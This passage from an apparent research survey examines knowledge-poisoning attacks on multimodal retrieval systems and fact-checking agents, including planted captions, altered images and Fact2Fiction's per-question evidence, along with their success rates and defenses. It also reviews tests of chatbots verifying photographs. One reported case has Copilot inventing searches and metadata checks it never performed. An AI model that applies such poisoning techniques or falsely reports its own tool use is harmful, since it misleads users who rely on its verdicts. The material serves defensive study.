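| MultimodalQA, access to CLIP | 8.8% | 88.8% | 11.2% | 56.8% |
| WebQA, no attack | 60.3% | – | 26.0% | – |
| WebQA, no access | 50.5% | 58.1% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| WebQA, access to CLIP | 10.9% | 99.8% | 16.0% | 23.0% |

On MultimodalQA, LLaVA received only the top-ranked entry. An attacker with access to CLIP got the planted entry ranked first for 88.8% of questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer for only 56.8%. LLaVA therefore did not give the attacker's answer in at least a third of the cases where it received the planted entry.

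On WebQA, the search returned almost every planted entry, yet LLaVA gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. Ha and colleagues point out that LLaVA received two entries per question, so a genuine entry could correct the false one. That can explain only part of the result, because the search returned few genuine entries. LLaVA also answered only 26.0% of these questions correctly before the attack, so it may have had trouble producing any specific answer, including the attacker's.

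Adding a second ranking stage, as most teams in the AVerImaTeC competition did, had mixed effects. When LLaVA reranked the top five entries using their pictures and captions, the planted entry came first 74.4% of the time for the attacker with access to CLIP, down from 88.8%, but 55.2% of the time for the attacker without it, up from 36.0%. The second stage ranks entries by their relevance to the question, and a false caption written for that question is highly relevant.

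Ha and colleagues also tried to spoil the answers to all questions at once. An attacker with access to the search program, the reranker and the answering model reduced correct answers on WebQA to between 0.0% and 0.6% by planting a single entry. On MultimodalQA, 1.6% to 23.2% of answers were still correct, although the paper's text also mentions zero there. Few real attackers would have access to all three. The attack made the model reply "sorry" to everything, which users would notice much sooner than a plausible wrong answer.

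### Collections of several hundred thousand entries

Liu and colleagues used much larger collections, InfoSeek with 481,782 captioned pictures and OVEN with 335,135. They chose 50 questions from each, all with a picture attached, and planted five entries per question. The attacker knew the questions but not the collection's contents or the answering model. They attacked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

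The simpler version of the attack pairs the question's own picture with a false text and requires no access to the search program. On InfoSeek, planted entries took all three places in the search results, and the models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average. The other version uses a picture that fits the false text, so a moderator is less likely to notice the planted entry, but it requires full access to the search program. With this version, planted entries took 97% of the places, and the models gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Correct answers fell from 94% to 2% with the first version and to 6% with the second.

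The size of the collection gave little protection, probably because a planted entry competes only with the few genuine entries that closely match the question. But with five planted entries for three places, the models usually received no genuine evidence, so the 98% measures how often they accept unanimous evidence. When the search returned more entries than the attacker had planted, the second version became much less effective, while the first still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

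An attacker can also cause wrong answers without writing any false text. In *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker submitted only pictures to the InfoSeek collection, and the collection's own model captioned them correctly. The pictures were irrelevant to the questions, but the attacker, who had access to the search program and the captioning model, altered them to rank highly. Planting three pictures for each of 1,000 questions made an average of 77.6% of previously correct answers wrong. Planting only three for a whole category of questions still made 51.6% wrong. All four answering models were fairly small open models.

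This attack displaces the genuine evidence without adding anything useful. In one example, a model that had correctly named a species of grape answered "Unknown" after the attack. A fact-checking system would probably answer "not enough evidence", or reject a true claim, as DEFAME and Qwen3.5-9B sometimes did when they found no support.

### Changing only the text beside a picture

In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) left the pictures unchanged and altered only the attached text, such as captions and tags. This is realistic for news archives and shops, where often more people can edit the descriptions than the pictures. The attacker knew the questions but had no access to the search program or the answering model. They tested the attack on 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, with four search programs and two older models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

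The reported success rate of up to 91% comes from one combination, BLIP-2 with the search program SigLIP on MultimodalQA. Even without an attack, SigLIP returned the right picture for only 15.2% of MultimodalQA questions. With the other three search programs, the planted caption ranked first for 38% to 44% of these questions, and the attack succeeded for 37% to 53%. On WebQA, success ranged from 24% to 67%.

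Some of these successes must be coincidences, because the researchers counted any answer that appeared in the planted caption as a success. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, for example, the attack counted as successful for 25.4% of questions, although the search returned the planted caption for only 11.4%. The drop in accuracy is a safer measure. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA.

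### When the attacker doesn't know the question

In all the attacks so far, the attacker knows what users will ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested an attacker who didn't. This attacker had only a sample of the collection and used it to find typical images that many future questions would resemble. The attacker then planted 40 images with misleading reports in each of five collections of chest X-rays or tissue images, making up less than 1% of each collection. The reports contained plausible medical errors because models often correct obvious ones.

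The researchers attacked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med. Performance fell by only 8.78% on average, but it fell much more when the search returned a planted entry. The table gives GPT-5's scores, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The attack column shows results with CLIP as the search program.

| Task | No search | Search, no attack | Search, attack | Only cases with a planted entry |
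|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC X-rays, true or false | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| MIMIC X-rays, multiple choice | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
| IU X-rays, true or false | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| CRC100k tissue images | 45.4 | 92.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 |

In the last column, GPT-5 did worse than it had with no search. On tissue images it did no better than guessing, but on the IU X-rays its score dropped very little. The cases in this column may be harder than average, so the planted report may not account for the whole difference.

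### Attacks on fact-checking agents

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly attacked DEFAME and InFact, a text-only system that splits each claim into questions. Both systems ran on GPT-4o mini and searched a stored collection averaging 823 items per claim. The claims were text only. The attacker had no access to the systems' internal workings but could submit a claim and read the verdict and explanation before planting evidence.

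The table shows how often an attack reversed a correct verdict, from supported to refuted or vice versa. The simple system searches once for the whole claim. PoisonedRAG is an older attack that targets the whole claim, while Fact2Fiction plants evidence for each question a system is likely to generate about the claim.

| Attack | Planted items, relative to genuine ones | DEFAME | InFact | Simple system |
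|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating or denying the claim | 1% | 17.8% | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| Restating or denying the claim | 8% | 18.2% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 1% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 42.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 8% | 42.4% | 45.3% | 57.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 1% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 65.7% |

About eight planted items per claim were enough to reverse more than 40% of verdicts. He and colleagues tested only claims that a system had judged correctly before the attack, so verdicts that changed by chance between runs also count as successful attacks.

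Splitting a claim into questions gave some protection against the older attack. For example, one false claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Planted testimony from friends might suggest that the letter existed, but an agent that also asks who first published the story can find that it came from a satirical website. Fact2Fiction overcomes this protection by planting false answers to such questions too.

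The explanations also helped the attacker. Fact2Fiction's success rate against InFact with 1% planted evidence fell from 46.0% to 33.6% when it no longer used the explanations to decide which parts of a claim to focus on. This creates a tradeoff for fact-checking, because people need an explanation to judge whether a verdict is justified.

The attack would probably be harder on the open web. He and colleagues put their evidence straight into the collection, whereas a search engine has to index a new page and rank it among the top three results before DEFAME will read it. Many tests also limit evidence by date, so a planted page would need a convincing earlier date to be used in them. A system that checks fresh claims for readers has less reason to apply such a limit.

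Still, an attacker could plausibly plant material in public sources. The collection in *Fact2Fiction* came from Google searches covering 397,491 sources, some of which let anyone post. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, cite earlier research in which an attacker could add content to Wikipedia snapshots and two large web image collections for less than $60.

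The simpler attack from Liu and colleagues is the most worrying for reverse image search, which is designed to find other pages with the same photograph, including a new page with a false caption. A picture altered to suit CLIP may not rank well in Google Lens or TinEye, because they work differently.

### Many copies of one false caption

A false caption often spreads to many pages, which may look like independent confirmation. The crudest attack in the table above gives some evidence about the effect of repetition, since it only restates a false claim or denies a true one. Increasing the planted items from about eight to about 66 made almost no difference. DEFAME retrieves five items per search, so a few copies may already fill all five places, and repeating a claim adds no new detail.

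However, a few copies can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes duplicate pictures, which reduced their simpler attack from five planted entries per question to one. The share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN, so a single planted entry among three still decided most answers. Neither experiment used real websites that had copied a caption from each other, where different names and dates could make the copies more convincing.

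Deleting duplicates would also be a poor defense for reverse image search. The filter from Liu and colleagues detects only identical files, so resaving a picture would defeat it, and a fact-checker needs the copies to find older captions. A better defense would keep every copy but count pages that repeat the same caption as one source.

### Filters and comparisons between text and image

Liu and colleagues tested several other defenses on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the InfoSeek collection. The last four rows come from a smaller test with 20 questions.

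| Defense | Attacker's answers, question's own picture | Attacker's answers, fitting picture | Correct answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Rewording the question | 95% | 74% | – |
| None (20 questions) | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Searching by picture only | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Searching by text only | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Separate searches, results merged | 85% | 65% | 60% |

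The changes to the search reduced the number of correct answers by more than would be acceptable in most systems. The researchers also cleaned all 335,135 OVEN pictures to remove hidden alterations. This lowered the success rate of the fitting-picture attack by 66 percentage points, but lowered the simpler attack's rate by only four because the simpler attack's pictures had no alterations to remove. Accuracy without an attack fell from 82% to 70%, and the cleaning took 23 hours on four high-end processors.

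Comparing captions with their pictures rarely exposes these attacks. Ha and colleagues used CLIP to flag poorly matched entries and caught none of the planted ones. A second filter, which looked for odd wording or signs of image alteration, caught 7.2% to 10.4% of the entries aimed at single questions and 3.2% to 4.0% of those aimed at all questions. Its threshold allowed 5% false alarms, so it flagged entries aimed at all questions no more often than harmless ones. Edemacu and Shokri found that false captions matched their pictures about as closely as genuine ones did. In the attack by Ju and colleagues, the captions are correct, so even a perfect comparison would not flag them.

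Similar filters barely reduced how often the search returned the planted medical images. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), the image forensics tool TruFor blocked 3.89% of 180 pictures edited to support a wrong answer. Checking captions of the same pictures for malicious instructions and verifying them against the web blocked 22.78%.

Text filters look for planted passages that resemble each other or stand out from the rest. Removing tight clusters of similar passages reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% against DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% against InFact. The same filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 10.0% against DEFAME and 13.9% against InFact. Fact2Fiction's planted evidence is more varied because it answers several different questions.

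Qazi and colleagues found that another filter, RAGDefender, caught only 27% to 38% of fluent false evidence, compared with 94% in its original tests. Their own filter, GLAD, compares 20 retrieved sentences by meaning and vocabulary and drops the ten that fit least well with the others. It caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences, although dropping ten at random would catch about 50%. They planted false sentences only in the evidence used to train the fact-checking model, so the study doesn't test a system that finds a false page while checking a new claim.

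GLAD assumes that most of the retrieved evidence is genuine. If nine of ten pages repeat a false caption and the tenth has the original, a filter like this could remove the original as an outlier.

### Judging whether a source is reliable

A system can also judge the evidence before using it. Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, gave GPT-4o mini 110 factual questions with genuine or falsified text and pictures. The model answered each question from memory, from the text alone, and from the text and picture together. Several methods then chose among the three answers. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how well trusted evidence supports the chosen answer.

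| Method | Genuine text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text and picture | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Answer most similar to the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| Model judges the text's reliability | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Model judges reliability and compares answers | 0.881 | 0.751 |

Choosing the answer most similar to the others gave no protection. Two of the three answers relied on the same false text, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Agreement between pages that copied the same caption wouldn't be either.

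Judging the text's reliability worked much better, and when the text was false, the method always used the answer from memory. The false passages were probably easier to recognize than Fact2Fiction's, which are designed not to contradict each other. The model judged reliability only from the retrieved material, without outside ratings of publishers. False captions and altered pictures did little harm when the text was genuine. But these questions could mostly be answered from text, so captions would matter more when checking a photograph.

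How well the defense works depends on the model that judges the evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method in the last row raised the score on false text from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the score on genuine text from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B, it lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255.

Falling back on memory also works only if the model already knows the answer. A model that rejected bad evidence about a recent photograph would often have nothing reliable left, and the sensible verdict would then be "not enough evidence".

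## Tests and reported errors of public chatbots asked to verify photographs

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tools and could usually read their output. Someone who uploads a photograph to ChatGPT, or tags the chatbot Grok in a reply on X, often sees only the answer, which may come from a reverse image search, a text search, or only what the model learned in training. Tests of these products show how often the answers are wrong, but they provide much less information about the causes of the errors.

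### The Tow Center's ten photographs

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten news photographs by professional photojournalists. The chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and GPT-5. Each had to judge whether a photograph was real and identify its location, date and source. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

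An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer, and 14 of 280 answers (5%) did. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. If the queries were divided equally among the chatbots, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six chatbots gave three in total. Some of the other answers were partly right. The chatbots identified locations most often, then dates, then photographers.

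The main problem was that most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words. Perplexity identified Spanish license plates, southern European buildings and muddy brown water in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, and its searches found the right event, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got completely right. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. An ordinary reverse image search found news articles with the same photograph and its credit.

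A description can also fit many photographs. ChatGPT o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling" describes both. GPT-5 sometimes gave the addresses of pages that contained the photograph itself, which suggests that it had run a reverse image search. CJR thinks such searches partly explain GPT-5's better results.

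All ten photographs were genuine, but every chatbot labeled at least one as AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because, according to its answer, a thorough reverse search had found no copy in the news media. Even if it had run such a search, finding no copy would not have justified rejecting the photograph, as with DEFAME and the fish on the power lines. The answers also depended on the file, and a chatbot might label a downloaded photograph as AI-generated but a screenshot of it as real, or the reverse.

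The model o4-mini-high made this mistake most often, mislabeling six photographs. Yet it had come first in 500 geolocation tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google Lens beat most of the other models in those tests. Working out a location from signs and buildings is evidently a different skill from judging whether a photograph is genuine. Geolocation is most useful for new photographs, because a reverse image search has no earlier copies to find.

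A chatbot may invent its account of a search. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot reported that it had read the camera metadata, run the picture through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, and checked US copyright records. But the file was a screenshot with no camera metadata. Copilot concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. Users can't tell whether a search failed or never ran unless the product shows its tool calls separately.

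### Asking before and after the fact-check

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, ran a longer trial with more recent claims. From February 2026, its reporters asked several chatbots a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their fact-check, and asked again afterward. The models were ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the claims were about videos or text, but claims about photographs were also common.

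In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Some of those 33 entries cover several models, so they amount to 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 from ChatGPT and 7 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so error rates can't be calculated from these counts.

Three of the models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and four accepted an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. Models also misidentified genuine pictures. Grok identified a photograph of a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

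The second round of questions allows a rough comparison of answers with and without evidence. After the fact-checks appeared, every model that had been wrong about the plane window corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about the picture of Earth, but two other Gemini models didn't. Full Fact lists six errors after publication, five of them repeated and one new. Other websites may also have published corrections, so the improvement can't all be credited to Full Fact. Still, it suggests that these chatbots depend heavily on someone else having checked the picture first, and so are little help in the first hours after an event.

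OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method, which used the companies' developer interfaces. These can behave differently from the consumer apps. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were probably already online.

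OpenAI's other objection, that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, is more serious because a model may sometimes have answered without seeing the picture. That could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT identified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and "the East Lancs car boot sale". Answering without seeing the image is still a failure, since a model that can't open a link should report that, but it doesn't show how well the model reads images.

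### When the search itself returns the false caption

An earlier investigation, Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), is clearer about the evidence the model received. Google Lens sometimes shows a model-written summary above its search results. Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos it had already checked. For at least ten videos, the summary either failed to recognize fake footage or made a false statement about what the still showed. For four, it repeated the false claim from social media. One summary described a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, India, as people on Dover Beach in England.

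Google reproduced some of the errors and attributed them to the search results. Lens had matched the pictures to web pages and posts with false captions, and the summaries had drawn on those captions. The planted captions in *Poisoned-MRAG* were designed to have the same effect, but here nobody had to target the system, because popular false captions are easy to find. Google's explanation fits the four repeated claims well, but not the summary that described a video game clip as a SpaceX rocket launch. The summaries also changed when Full Fact repeated a search, so any single result may be hard to reproduce.

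### Photographs from Gaza placed in Iraq and Yemen

The best-documented individual errors concern photographs of hungry children in Gaza in the summer of 2025. Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl reaching for food in Gaza City on July 26. When X users asked Grok about the picture, it identified her as a girl from the Yazidi religious minority fleeing the Islamic State in Iraq in 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) quotes a reply that dates the photograph to August 10, 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes another reply that dates it to August 11 and credits it to Rodi Said of Reuters.

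Neither article establishes whether Grok searched for the image. Grok cited Reuters and "multiple fact-checks". Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of about the same age, but Dirga found no matching picture by him. Grok may have connected the image with Said's work from a description, as o4-mini-high seems to have done with the damaged kitchens. DW traced the photograph to the Associated Press with a Google reverse image search.

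On July 28, after other users objected and added context notes, Grok gave the correct photographer, date and city and cited the agency's archives. About 30 hours later, it again answered that the picture showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq.

A photograph by Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP shows nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on August 2, 2025. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. When users challenged this, Grok first replied that it relied on verified sources, then acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it again said the photograph was from Yemen. Because of Grok's answer, people accused a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph of spreading disinformation.

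Correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't retrain the model, so the correction probably helps later users only if a search finds it. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen when AFP tried it. Mistral trains its models partly on AFP's articles, but this training can't help with a photograph taken a few days earlier.

Corrections written by people seem to help when a chatbot uses them. Michigan Public (2025) reports on a study of more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the first three days of the war between Israel and Iran. Grok referred to X's Community Notes when users asked it to check something. The notes made its answers more consistent, though they still contradicted each other at times.

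The Gaza cases became news because the answers were wrong and spread widely. Grok's public replies are also much easier for reporters to find than private conversations with Claude or ChatGPT. The cases therefore show that such errors happen and can recur after a correction, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate or rank the chatbots.

### AI-generated pictures and videos

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on AI-generated videos, whereas the Tow Center used genuine photographs. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora adds a visible moving logo, which the researchers removed from one copy of each video with a free tool. They asked three chatbots whether each copy was real and whether it was AI-generated. The table shows how often the chatbots failed to identify the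 videos as AI-generated, counting refusals to answer as failures.

| Chatbot | Logo removed | Logo visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The logo accounted for most of the difference in results, so the chatbots were largely relying on a label. Grok once read the logo but attributed the clip to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

Every video was fake, so a chatbot could have scored perfectly by calling everything AI-generated. It could also have scored perfectly on the Tow Center's question about whether a photograph was real by calling every photograph genuine. Neither test alone can therefore show whether a chatbot distinguishes real pictures from synthetic ones. ChatGPT did badly on both, though the two tests used different ChatGPT models.

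An OpenAI representative acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT itself disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

Some chatbots have also accepted as authentic images made with their own company's tools. In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) investigated a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, called the picture authentic. AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. Gemini and Copilot also accepted a fake protest picture made with Gemini. The report doesn't show which tools the chatbots used to check the pictures.

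### Watermarks and signed credentials

On November 20, 2025, Google gave the Gemini app a more reliable way to recognize AI-generated pictures. Google's image generators embed an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the pixels. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, explain that when a user asks whether a picture is AI-generated, Gemini checks for the watermark and combines the result with "its own reasoning". Unlike an authenticity detector, this check relies on a signal that the generator deliberately added. In NewsGuard's small test of Google's own images, Gemini recognized all five with their visible watermarks removed.

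Gemini can also read Content Credentials, signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that Gemini shows which company signed the record, the edit history and whether AI was involved. If someone changes the file without properly updating the record, Gemini may report the credentials as invalid. Google (2026) announced that it was extending both checks to Search and Chrome.

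Finding a SynthID watermark can settle whether AI was involved in an image. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* cites one showing that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. But according to Google's help page, a SynthID watermark can mean that AI created or edited only part of an image. A real news photograph retouched with Gemini could therefore carry one too, and calling it "AI-generated" would be misleading.

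A missing watermark says much less, for several reasons:

- Another company's generator may have made the picture. Gemini recognizes only Google's watermarks, although other companies now use SynthID. A separate public tool, which Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes, also covers OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, but many generators remain outside it.
- The watermark may be too weak to detect. Google's help page warns that very simple pictures and small edits may not carry a detectable one, and that repeated alterations can destroy it.
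- Content Credentials are even easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, format changes and uploads among the causes.

Google's help page contradicts itself by saying that alterations sometimes remove the watermark, but also that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the picture. OpenAI is more careful, and its public checker gives no verdict when it finds no signal.

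Suppose that 50 of 100 doubtful pictures are genuine and 50 are synthetic, that Google's tools made 20 of the synthetic ones, and that Gemini finds the watermark in 18 of those 20. Of the 82 pictures without a detected watermark, 50 are genuine, so the probability that such a picture is genuine rises only from 50% to 61%.

Authenticity detectors and watermark checks can't show when or where someone took a genuine photograph. Content Credentials could help if the camera signed a record of the picture's origin and the record survived, but a copy on X may well have lost it.
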